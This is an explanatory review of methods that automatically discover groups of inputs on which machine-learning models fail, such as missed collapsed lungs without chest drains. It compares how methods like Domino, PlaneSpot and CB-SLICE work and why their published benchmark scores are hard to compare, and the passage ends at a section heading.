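# Comparing methods that detect systemic errors in machine-learning models

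## What is a systemic error, and what should a detection method return?

A machine-learning model has a systemic error when it performs markedly worse on a group of inputs that share a feature people can recognise and name. Developers usually judge a model by its average score on a test set. A small group barely affects that average, so a model can score well overall and still fail on most of the group. Since the late 2010s, researchers have written algorithms that search for such groups automatically. These discovery methods (called slice discovery or blindspot discovery methods in papers) take a trained model and labelled examples, and return groups of examples on which the model appears to fail. The methods are difficult to compare, partly because it is hard to say exactly what they should find.

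### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

The standard example comes from radiology. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and found one in 80% of them.

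The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. But a clinic most needs the model to detect untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, because patients with a drain already have a diagnosis.

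Some invented numbers show how little of this reaches the average. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 10,000 X-rays:

| Group | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 8,700 | 8,526 | 98% |
| No collapsed lung, drain present | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Collapsed lung, drain present | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,596 | 96% |

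The classifier scores 96% even though it misses half of the 200 untreated collapsed lungs, and it would still score 95% if it missed all of them. The hospital can fill in the middle rows only if somebody recorded which patients had a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a model's performance differs between subsets of the data that nobody has labelled. A misleading cue like the drain is one cause. Performance can also be worse on a subset because its cases are subtle or uncommon, or because their labels are poor. A hip-fracture model in the same study caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of a relatively uncommon type.

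The drain problem persists in some models newer than the 2019 network, but not every model has it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier finding that six newer models, which learn from X-rays paired with text, all do better on images with drains. Their own classifier, built on one of the six, showed only a small gap (0.840 against 0.812). A commercial product from Fujifilm showed no sign of the problem when Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested it on 114 cases. A drain was present in 45% of the cases it detected and 42% of those it missed. The sample is small, but the result fits the general point that a systemic error is specific to a model and its training data, so knowing the task is not enough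 to predict it.

### Terms and the formal problem

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. Chest X-rays with drains are a slice, and so are photographs of vintage cars, whether or not any model performs poorly on them. A blind spot is a slice on which the model performs significantly worse than elsewhere. Papers use different terms for nearly the same thing. *Domino* uses "systematic errors", *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses "systemic errors" and "blindspots", and recent papers such as *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) use "error slices". Strictly, the error is the model's behaviour and the blind spot is the set of inputs where it occurs.

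Plumb and colleagues give the problem a simple form. Let *f* be the trained model, *D* a set of labelled examples, and *p*(*f*, *S*) the model's performance on a subset *S*, measured for instance by accuracy. A blind spot is a subset *B* of *D* that is coherent, meaning that one human-understandable description fits its members, and for which

*p*(*f*, *B*) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* without *B*).

The model has true blind spots *B*₁ to *B*ₘ, but nobody knows how many there are or what they are. A discovery method receives only *f* and *D* and returns a list of reported groups, *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, ordered from most to least important. Researchers normally run it on examples held back from training, because a model's performance on its training data is a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

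The sign ≪ doesn't specify how much worse a group's performance must be, or what to compare it with. In their experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues require a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy relative to the rest of the data. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, compare a group with the average for its own class, and give 20 points as an example of a threshold. In the invented table, accuracy on collapsed lungs without a drain is 47 points below accuracy on the rest of the data and 36 points below the average for all collapsed lungs. Both definitions count this as a systemic error, but a smaller drop could count under only one of them.

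Coherence is the harder of the two requirements, because neither *f* nor *D* records which groups of inputs a person could name. Most methods rely on an embedding, which represents each input as a list of numbers so that similar inputs lie close together. The hope is that images in a cluster with a high error rate also share something a person can put into words.

That hope can fail in more than one way. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, point out that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation in an image, so a network's embedding may have lost the signal that causes the errors. They instead group X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail, and find that performance varies far more between these groups than between random ones. But visible or demographic differences do not readily explain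 the groups, and it is unclear what a radiologist would call them. By the definition above, a group without a name is not a blind spot, however badly the model does on it. This seems to be a limit of the definition rather than a fault in the experiment.

A group can easily meet either requirement alone. A random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but nothing in common. The group "all photographs of zebras" is coherent, but the model may make few errors on it. Plumb and colleagues describe a misleading group that meets both requirements. Suppose a model is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, and a method returns only the other 10%. The reported group is coherent and the model's accuracy on it is zero, yet the model handles zebras with people well. A reported group therefore has to be representative of the slice it comes from. To guard against high error rates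 that may come from sloppy grouping, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a candidate description only if errors become more frequent the better an input fits it.

Ordering the list is a separate problem, because the importance of an error depends on the user. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a car detector that struggles with racing cars and with photographs taken from inside a car. A Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about the racing cars, while a company building self-driving vehicles may not mind errors on the interior photographs. A method given only *f* and *D* has no information about the user, so it has to rank by something like error rate or group size.

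### Finding unknown groups and auditing named ones

The older way to look for uneven performance is to choose the groups first. An auditor compares the model's performance across recorded attributes, such as age, sex or the make of scanner. Halimi and colleagues describe this as the standard approach in medicine. Its large advantage is that every group is coherent from the start and the result needs no interpretation. But an audit can only find failures that follow attributes somebody thought to record.

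Datasets often have no labels for the attribute behind a systemic error. CheXpert, a widely used chest X-ray collection, doesn't label drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore trained a second network to detect them, which reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images, and discarded the images that this network classified with low confidence. Pedersen and colleagues used automatically generated drain labels for part of another collection. When they inspected five of the images by eye, three labelled "no drain" did show one. Drain labels are missing or unreliable in these collections even though researchers in this field have known about the attribute for years.

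When records have many attributes, a model will appear to perform badly on a few groups by chance. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, for example, there are 9,120 groups defined by some combination of three.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches. They added two kinds of artificial mark to chest X-rays, each correlated with the disease label, and treated one as recorded and the other as hidden. An audit by the recorded mark missed the much larger gap that the hidden mark caused. A discovery method that had no labels for either mark found groups that showed this gap. On unaltered X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, most groups had accuracy near 90%, but the discovery method found some below 60%, while the audit found none that low.

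This is good evidence that audits miss things, but weaker evidence that the method found blind spots in the full sense. The low-scoring X-ray groups matched none of the recorded attributes well, so it is unclear what their members have in common. In a second dataset, of skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 images on which the model was 5% accurate. Of these, 721 were benign, so nearly all of the group must be false alarms. The method clusters partly on the model's own predictions, so it may have grouped these images partly because they share a type of mistake, and not only because they show a similar type of lesion. However, images within the skin-lesion groups did tend to share visible traits such as colour and size.

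The two approaches can also work together. Earlier audits had found that chest X-ray models perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each, but nobody could explain why. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, ran a discovery method on pneumothorax classifiers. It returned groups that differed in how many patients had chest drains, which were also unevenly spread between the sexes. When the team adjusted the test set so that equal shares of men and women had drains, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that drains were the likely cause. The team also found that heart-monitor cables were a previously unreported cue for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the group on which the model performed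 worst and 10% of those from the group on which it performed best.

Two other families of tools make assumptions that discovery methods try to avoid. One uses counterfactual images, which are copies altered in a single respect. Erasing the drain from an X-ray and running the model again tests fairly directly whether the drain drives the prediction, but someone must already suspect the drain and have software that can erase it convincingly. The other family needs a person to take part throughout. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, a human labeller confirms whether particular examples belong to a suspected error slice, and the algorithm uses the answers to refine the slice.

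The boundary here is less clear than the definitions suggest, because even when a fully automatic method groups the images, someone still has to look at them and describe what they contain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, warn that clinicians may not be able to tell what failed or why from groups based only on an embedding. As a compromise, they have a model predict named attributes, such as age band or image quality, from the image itself, after calibration on a small set where the true values are known. This keeps the groups readable, but it again relies on a list that someone wrote in advance.

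People can look for systemic errors without a tool, but it is slow. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues show all 155 mistakes that a popular image classifier made when detecting cars, and invite readers to scroll through them to find the pattern, which is not easy. Their method sorted the same data into groups such as car interiors, vintage trucks and police vehicles, but at least one group had no obvious common feature.

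### What people do with the output

A reported group becomes useful once someone turns it into a claim about the model. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a self-driving car company whose detector seems to miss stop signs in snow could collect more footage in snowy regions or delay the launch there. Stanford AI Lab gives a similar example from medicine, where a diagnostic model that does poorly on younger patients probably should not be used in a children's hospital.

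Retraining is the other main response. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the influence of drains by training on X-rays in which annotators had outlined the collapsed lung. An earlier version of the model, trained with outlines for about half of the positive cases, had an AUC of 0.767 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.601 for those without. The final version, with outlines for all positive cases, had AUCs of 0.892 and 0.831. The gap shrank by more than half, but the final version was also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for the whole change.

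If the finding is wrong, this effort is wasted or does harm. If the detector reads stop signs in snow as well as anywhere else, the company has delayed a launch for nothing, and Johnson and colleagues note that retraining to fix the imaginary problem may worsen performance on other groups. A missed blind spot can do more harm, for example when patients with untreated collapsed lungs go undiagnosed or a regulator approves a model based on its average performance. Finding only some of the blind spots is also risky. Plumb and colleagues point out that repairing one often makes the model worse on others that its developers have not found. The company can at least check a false finding by gathering new photographs of snowy stop signs and measuring accuracy on them, but it would not know to run such a test for a blind spot missing from the list.

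## How do the methods being compared work?

The best-known discovery methods for images cluster an embedding and use the model's errors to decide which clusters matter. Methods that start from written descriptions began to appear around 2023, and one from 2026 works only on a special kind of model.

### Three design choices

Plumb and colleagues describe each older method by the embedding it uses, whether it reduces the embedding's dimensions, and the kind of model it uses to form groups.

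As a neural network processes an image, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. A method can take the list just before the final prediction from the model under test and use it as an embedding. It can also get embeddings from a separate network such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text to place an image close to words that describe it.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) argues for using the model's own embedding, the list of numbers that alone determines a classifier's prediction. If two kinds of image within a class had the same distribution of embeddings, the model would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the two kinds are at least partly separate in the embedding. But this guarantees less than a discovery method needs. The two kinds may differ only in how far they lie across the classifier's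 decision boundary, which the errors already reveal, and neither necessarily forms a neat cluster.

An outside embedding has the opposite strengths. Because CLIP learned from text, it tends to separate images by things people have words for, but it contains no information about what the tested model relies on. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that if a model depends on a cue such as a chest drain, its own embedding probably represents that cue. The outside network also has to suit the data, and CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the same team trained a similar network on 89,651 X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

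Embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, and clusters are usually easier to find in fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. UMAP and scvis are designed to keep each example near its original neighbours, even if this distorts longer distances. Any reduction may merge groups that were separate.

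The last choice limits the shape of the groups a method can return. Some methods fit Gaussian clusters, which are oval clouds of points that thin out from the centre. Others look for a single round region, or for simple rules about individual features.

| Method | Embedding | Reduction | What draws the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE (2020) | The tested model's own | UMAP to one or two dimensions, or none | Gaussian clusters within each class |
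| Barlow (2020) | A separate, adversarially trained network | None, but it keeps only 20 features | A shallow decision tree |
| Spotlight (2022) | The tested model's own | None | One round region at a time |
| Domino (2022) | CLIP or a similar network | PCA to 128 dimensions | A Gaussian mixture that includes labels and predictions |
| PlaneSpot (2022) | The tested model's own | scvis to two dimensions | A Gaussian mixture that includes the model's confidence |

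### Adding the errors to the clusters

A standard Gaussian mixture model treats the data as several oval clusters and estimates the centre, spread and size of each. It would sort chest X-rays by whatever varies most, perhaps the patient's build or the scanner, regardless of where the classifier fails. Domino and PlaneSpot both change the mixture so that errors affect the grouping.

Domino has three steps: embed, slice and describe. It first computes an embedding *zᵢ* for each image with CLIP or a similar network, and applies PCA if the embedding is large. It then fits a mixture in which each group *j* has a cloud of embeddings and also two sets of proportions, one for the true labels *y* of its members and one for the model's predictions *ŷ*. The fitting procedure chooses the groups that maximise

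ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*j*) · *P*(*zᵢ* | *j*) · *P*(*yᵢ* | *j*)ᵞ · *P*(*ŷᵢ* | *j*)ᵞ.

For each image *i*, the inner sum runs over all the groups. *P*(*j*) is group *j*'s share of the data. The next term is high if the image lies near the group's centre, and the last two are high if the image's label and prediction are typical of the group. The weight γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the position. When γ = 0, the formula is an ordinary mixture model.

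An example with invented numbers shows why the weight γ matters. Suppose the classifier missed a collapsed lung in an X-ray that could be placed in either of two groups. In group A, 90% of the images show a collapsed lung and the classifier predicts "healthy" for 90%, so the last two terms multiply to 0.81 at γ = 1. In group B, the labels are the same but the classifier predicts "healthy" for only 10%, so they multiply to 0.09. The product is 9 times larger for group A, but small differences in position across an embedding of 128 numbers can easily make the embedding term larger for group B by more than that. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the factor of 9 becomes about 3.5 billion.

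A high γ therefore produces groups with more consistent errors, possibly at the cost of coherence. The team advises users to lower γ when the groups make no sense and raise it when the model does well on them. This advice is practical but relies on the user's judgement, so two people running Domino on the same model could get different groups.

An algorithm called expectation-maximisation fits the mixture. It alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and updating the groups to match. The starting point affects the result, so Domino begins with groups that each contain almost only one kind of outcome, such as missed collapsed lungs or false alarms. When Domino instead started from clusters based on the embedding alone, the final groups mixed different outcomes.

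Domino fits 25 groups and returns the ones where the proportions of positive labels and positive predictions differ most. This rule can miss a group in which the classifier is always wrong. If half the group were missed collapsed lungs and half were false alarms, 50% of the labels and 50% of the predictions would be positive, so the difference would be zero. Starting each group with one kind of outcome makes such a mixture less likely.

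The final step is to describe each group. Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. Without the subtraction, a group of vintage cars might be described only as "car". Domino then picks the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the result. For everyday photographs, the candidate phrases were 10,000 common words from English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of". For X-rays, they came from physicians' reports. Domino can only choose from the candidate list, so it may group the right images and still describe them badly.

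Domino combines PCA with a mixture model that accounts for errors, and similar methods exist outside images. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, lists one called EDisa.

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced, works on one class at a time, such as all the images of collapsed lungs. It takes the tested model's embedding of each image and uses scvis to place the image on a two-dimensional map. Biologists had used scvis to identify cell types, which also involves finding small groups in data with many dimensions. PlaneSpot rescales both map coordinates to run from 0 to 1, then adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight *w*. If *w* is large enough, two X-rays that are close together on the map will end up far apart when the model has high confidence in the correct class for one and low confidence for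 the other.

It then fits an ordinary Gaussian mixture to the three columns, using the Bayesian information criterion to choose the number of clusters. This criterion favours a close fit to the data but penalises each extra parameter, so another cluster has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its parameters.

PlaneSpot's confidence column resembles an approach that Eyuboglu and colleagues tried and rejected. They report that adding each example's loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction was) to the embedding often failed to find the blind spots, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it. PlaneSpot avoids much of this problem because the confidence is one of three columns rather than one of hundreds.

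PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. The invented hospital data from the previous section had 200 collapsed lungs without a drain, and the classifier missed 100 of them. A cluster of exactly those 200 images would score 0.5 × 100 = 50. The 800 collapsed lungs with a drain would score 0.05 × 40 = 2, and a cluster of five missed cases would score 1 × 5 = 5. Ranking by error rate alone would have put the cluster of five first.

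A drawback of the two-dimensional map is that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss some blind spots in it. When Plumb and colleagues inspected maps of several large datasets, known blind spots stood apart from other images, but many appeared as small clusters or odd shapes. A person looking at the map might find more of them.

### Regions, rules and clusters within classes

Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search the model's own embedding for one region where the average loss is as high as possible. Each example with embedding *xᵢ* gets a weight

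*kᵢ* = max(1 − τ‖*xᵢ* − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 at a distance set by τ. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, as long as the weights add up to at least a minimum size *S*. Without the minimum, the region could shrink onto the single worst example. Plumb and colleagues class these regions as Gaussian, but a Gaussian never quite reaches zero, whereas a spotlight has a definite edge.

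The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. To find another region, the algorithm reduces each example's loss in proportion to its weight in the previous region, then starts again. d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum region size, *S*, at 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. Regions of about 0.1% were too selective for their examples to share a recognisable trait, and regions of about 10% included too many examples that the model handled well. They compared the sizes by eye, so choosing *S* depends on judgement, as choosing γ does.

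Because the search uses losses, Spotlight can find a problem that affects several classes at once. It also works on models that aren't classifiers, such as film recommenders. But a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm can have the same loss, and the objective does nothing to separate them.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, which returns rules instead of regions. Barlow takes features from a separate network trained adversarially, meaning it learned to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to fool it. People can more easily interpret pictures of what such a network's features respond to. For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested model is right or wrong. It then trains a decision tree, at most three questions deep,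 to predict the errors.

In one example, the tree split photographs of purses by a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. The model's error rate was 31% on all purses and 42% on those with low values for the feature, which accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% on the remaining purses. The error rate on purses with low values is therefore about 21 points higher than on the rest of the class, but only 11 points higher than the class average. Whether this counts as a systemic error depends on which comparison the definition uses.

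The purse group includes both the photographs the model got right and those it got wrong, so its error rate describes the whole group. Barlow ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their share of all errors. For the same set of groups, this gives the same order as PlaneSpot's ranking, because dividing every score by the total number of errors doesn't change the order. The user still has to work out what a feature means. To help, Barlow provides the six images that activate the feature most, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and altered images that exaggerate the feature.

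Sohoni and colleagues built GEORGE to train models that do well on their worst group, and only its first stage is a discovery method. That stage splits each class into clusters using the model's own embedding, usually after applying UMAP. In its basic form, the clustering ignores errors, so anyone using it for discovery has to measure the model's performance on each cluster afterwards.

The team found that standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and models often do worst on small groups. GEORGE therefore first chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares how close each example is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. It then divides the data into finer clusters to recover small groups, and filters out the finer clusters that look spurious.

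### Making coherence part of the objective

All the methods so far rely on nearby examples sharing a trait that can be named. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents MCSD, which explicitly scores how close the examples are to one another and maximises that score together with the loss.

The method starts by computing an outside embedding, normally CLIP's for images, and linking each image to its ten nearest neighbours. A group in which many links run between members is compact, even if it forms a long curved band that no round region would fit. Each image gets a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, and an optimiser chooses the weights that maximise

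Σᵢ *wᵢ*ℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*,

where ℓᵢ is the image's loss and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i*. The weights may add up to no more than a fixed share of the dataset, typically 1% or 5%. The images with the highest weights form the group.

Each chosen image raises the sum through its own loss and its links to other chosen images. The sum also favours groups with fewer links to images outside them, although the formula has no term for those links. This is because every image has exactly ten outgoing links, so for a group of fixed size, each extra link inside it means one fewer leading out.

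The weight λ sets how much loss to give up for compactness. In a test on photographs of people with blond hair, Yu and colleagues raised λ from 0.8 to 3. Compactness rose from 3.7 to 8.0, but the model's accuracy on the returned group also rose, from 18% to 45%, which was still well below its 76% accuracy on all blond people. A large enough λ could presumably return a very compact group on which the model does about as well as usual.

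MCSD uses losses rather than class predictions, so it can analyse an object detector, which Domino and PlaneSpot can't do in their standard forms. On driving scenes, MCSD returned groups of pedestrians and traffic lights photographed at night. It returns one group at a time, so to find another, a user removes the first group from the data and runs the method again.

### Starting from words

Methods that cluster the data first must then describe each cluster in words, and these descriptions can be nonsensical. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites earlier work in which automatic descriptions included "a photo of skiing at sandal". Like several methods from 2023 onwards, HiBug2 reverses the order by having a language model first name attributes, which are then used to form the groups.

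HiBug2 gives pairs of images to a GPT model that can process pictures and prompts it for attributes that distinguish them. It also prompts for attributes likely to make the task hard. The attributes describe the main object (such as its colour), the background (such as clutter) or the whole image (such as its sharpness). The GPT model then lists possible values, called tags, for each attribute and assigns each image its tags. A slice is any combination of tags. One example is a white teddy bear that isn't holding anything, which one of the tested classifiers tended to confuse with a polar bear.

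Because the number of tag combinations grows quickly, HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time, dropping any combination with fewer than ten images. This is safe because adding a tag can never increase the number of images. HiBug2 can't drop a combination early just because the model does well on it, since a model may do well on white bears overall but badly on white bears in snow. Instead, after the search, it discards any slice on which the model does better than on the broader slice it came from.

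Chen and colleagues count a slice as an error slice if the model's performance on it is at least 0.2 below its overall performance. By this rule they found 1,086 error slices for a small classifier of five kinds of bear, and 4,808 for an object detector. Some are probably due to chance. A model that is right 80% of the time, with no blind spots, will get five or fewer right in about 3% of random groups of ten images. Larger groups are much less likely to score this badly by chance, but a search through thousands of combinations will include many small groups. The slices also overlap heavily, so many of them may reflect the same problem.

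HiBug2 can also suggest slices that the test data don't contain. It can replace one tag in a known error slice with the most similar alternative, or prompt the GPT model for tag combinations likely to cause errors. Someone then has to find or make such images to check whether the model fails on them.

Tags can't fully describe some failures. An object detector might miss a bicycle because a person is standing in front of it, or report a truck where there is a dumpster that looks like one. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't record what is hiding the bicycle. GH-ESD, the method from Zhang and colleagues, therefore tests whole phrases. It tests them on individual objects rather than entire images, because a street scene may contain ten cars that the detector found and one bicycle that it missed.

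The phrases come from two sources. A large language model, given a description of the task, lists conditions that usually make it hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Other phrases come from the data: a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, writes captions for particular regions, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then has to answer yes or no to whether each object fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD converts the strength of the two answers into a score between 0 and 1:

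*c* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)),

where *z*_yes and *z*_no are the numbers the model produces for "yes" and "no" before it picks an answer.

To check a hypothesis, GH-ESD takes the objects that score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It slides a window along the list, fits a straight line of error against score in each window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. In published examples, the hypothesis "suitcases that will not close" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because errors showed no consistent trend, and cars largely hidden by trees were too rare to judge.

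The test protects against some mistakes by the vision-language model, since objects that it matched wrongly shouldn't produce a steady rise in errors. But taking the steepest of many short lines makes it more likely that a slope will appear by chance. The team also tried a rank correlation with a correction for testing many hypotheses and got almost the same results, which is reassuring. In principle, the test could still miss a systemic error if a detector failed equally often at every score above 0.5, because there would be no upward trend, however high the error rate.

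### Clustering mistakes about concepts

The methods that produce text use a second model to write it, and that model may describe something other than the cause of the error. CB-SLICE, from Konforti and colleagues, avoids this by working on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. If the predicted class is wrong, the cause must be in the predicted concepts or in how the model combined them.

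CB-SLICE uses only the examples the model misclassified. For each concept, it sets the prediction to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the class probabilities change. It weights each change by the probability the model had given to that value, and keeps the concepts with the largest average effect for each class. A concept predicted with certainty scores zero, even if the prediction is wrong, because setting it to the value it already has changes nothing and the other value has zero weight. This step therefore favours concepts the model is uncertain about, though it did improve the results in the team's own tests.

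The method then fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's raw scores for the selected concepts. Extra terms in the objective push members of a group to share both the true concepts and the predicted ones, much as Domino's mixture uses true and predicted classes. To explain a group, CB-SLICE changes each concept again and finds which changes most affect membership. In a task where the model adds two handwritten digits, one group contained sums in which the model had misread a 3 on the right as a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6.

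Sometimes every concept in the explanation is correct but the predicted class is still wrong. This usually means the combination of concepts was rare in training. The model can then be repaired with more examples of the pair, whereas if it had misread the digits, it would need clearer examples of those digits.

Since the groups contain only mistakes, CB-SLICE can't rank them by error rate. It ranks them by how consistently the model chose the same wrong class, how similar the members are, and whether the group is reasonably large. To learn how well the model does on a whole slice, a user also has to find the correctly classified examples that share the reported concepts.

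### What each method needs and returns

All of these methods need labelled test data, but their other requirements and their outputs vary widely.

| Method | Needs from the tested model | Needs from elsewhere | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Embedding | Nothing | Clusters covering each class |
| Spotlight | Embedding and losses | Nothing | A few regions, with a weight for each example |
| Barlow | Predictions | An adversarially trained network | Rules about features, with pictures of each feature |
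| Domino | Predictions | An embedding shared by images and text, and a list of phrases | Groups with membership probabilities and descriptions |
| PlaneSpot | Embedding and confidence | Nothing | A ranked list of clusters |
| MCSD | Losses | An embedding | One set of examples at a time |
| HiBug2 | Performance on each example | A language model that accepts images | Combinations of tags, often thousands |
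| GH-ESD | Errors on each object | A language model and a vision-language model | Written hypotheses, with a score for each object |
| CB-SLICE | Concept predictions from a concept bottleneck model | Concept labels for training that model | Ranked clusters of mistakes, with the concepts behind them |

A method's requirements limit where it can be used. A hospital that buys predictions from a commercial X-ray service can't see the service's internal embedding, so it couldn't use GEORGE, Spotlight or PlaneSpot. It could use Domino if it had a suitable embedding for X-rays. To use CB-SLICE, it would have to train its own concept bottleneck model, whose mistakes might not match the service's.

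Extra inputs can also make an error easier for a method to find. In one test, Konforti and colleagues coloured most pairs of 1s red so that the model would rely on the colour, and the concept labels used to train the model included "red". Their bird test included labels for the background, which was the misleading cue. CB-SLICE works directly with the list of concepts, so it would have a harder time if nobody had labelled the colour. The rival methods benefited indirectly because they ran on the same models. Methods that use language models have a different advantage, since the language model may already have learned from published work that detectors perform worse at night or with partly hidden objects.

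Some methods' outputs are hard to score. Precision-at-k requires a ranking of a group's members from most to least typical. Domino, Spotlight and GH-ESD provide one, but HiBug2 only checks whether an image has the required tags, so all the members tie. MCSD returns a set from the data it has analysed, but no rule for deciding whether new images belong to it. To test it on new data, Yu and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise members of the set, so the scores depend partly on how well that network learned.

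The methods also differ in how many groups they report. d'Eon and colleagues present three to five for each model, whereas HiBug2 can return thousands. If a benchmark checks only whether any reported group matches the planted error, HiBug2 has far more chances to succeed. If the benchmark limits every method to ten groups, HiBug2's result will depend heavily on how it ranks its groups.

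## Why can published results not be compared directly?

Researchers often test discovery methods on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, because models tend to fail on birds in the wrong setting. Zhang and colleagues list a perfect score of 1.00 for the method Domino on this dataset, while Konforti and colleagues report scores between 0.53 and 0.72. Both papers use precision-at-10, the share of a reported group's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the true blind spot. The scores probably differ because of details of the experiments, many of which appear only in the appendices.

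Researchers also have an older disagreement about what to measure. Plumb and colleagues found that some earlier papers measured the size or error rate of the reported groups, while others compared the groups with blind spots that the researchers already knew about. Both approaches have flaws that a shared dataset wouldn't fix.

### Scoring a group by its error rate

According to Plumb and colleagues, the papers on Spotlight and Barlow judged reported groups by their size or error rate. These measures are convenient because they work on any model, even one whose true blind spots are unknown. But neither measure considers whether the images in a group have anything in common, so a random handful of misclassified images would get the best possible score for error rate.

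A coherent group can also be misleading, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of photographs that show zebras with people. Suppose the model is right on 180 of 200 such photographs. Method A returns only the 20 mistakes and method B returns all 200 photographs, so the error rate is 100% for A's group and 10% for B's. If the model is also about 90% accurate on everything else, these photographs are not a blind spot, but method A still gets the top score on error rate.

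Discovery methods are prone to this because they use the errors to choose their groups. CB-SLICE is an extreme case, since all its groups contain only errors and would get the top score.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) describe the general problem of using the same data both to find a pattern and to measure its strength. They tested the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on samples from two public question-answering benchmarks, where it got 44% and 51% of the questions wrong. SliceLine, an algorithm that searches combinations of recorded attributes, found groups with error rates of 55–57% on one benchmark and 85–93% on the other.

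The team then checked individual properties of the questions, such as their length. Their procedure, JANUS, measures the gap in error rate between questions with and without each property, and compares it with the gaps that appear after randomly shuffling which questions have the property. It then rechecks the remaining properties using questions held back from the search. No property passed on either benchmark. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, a property had a gap of 36 percentage points in the data used to find it and only 5 points in the held-back data.

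These results don't refute SliceLine's groups, since JANUS tested properties one at a time and SliceLine combined up to three. The samples were also small. On the benchmark where SliceLine found the highest error rates, JANUS had an 80% chance of confirming a real gap only if the gap was at least about 46 points. The experiment supports the claim that a gap can shrink on new data more strongly than the claim that the model's errors have no pattern.

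Scoring on new data would expose method A's mistake, provided the method has a rule for deciding which new images belong to its group. The error rate on new photographs of zebras with people would be about 10%. Yu and colleagues form groups on one set of data and score them on another. However, a group whose images have nothing nameable in common can also have a high error rate on new data, so this precaution doesn't ensure that groups are coherent.

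### Comparing groups with known blind spots

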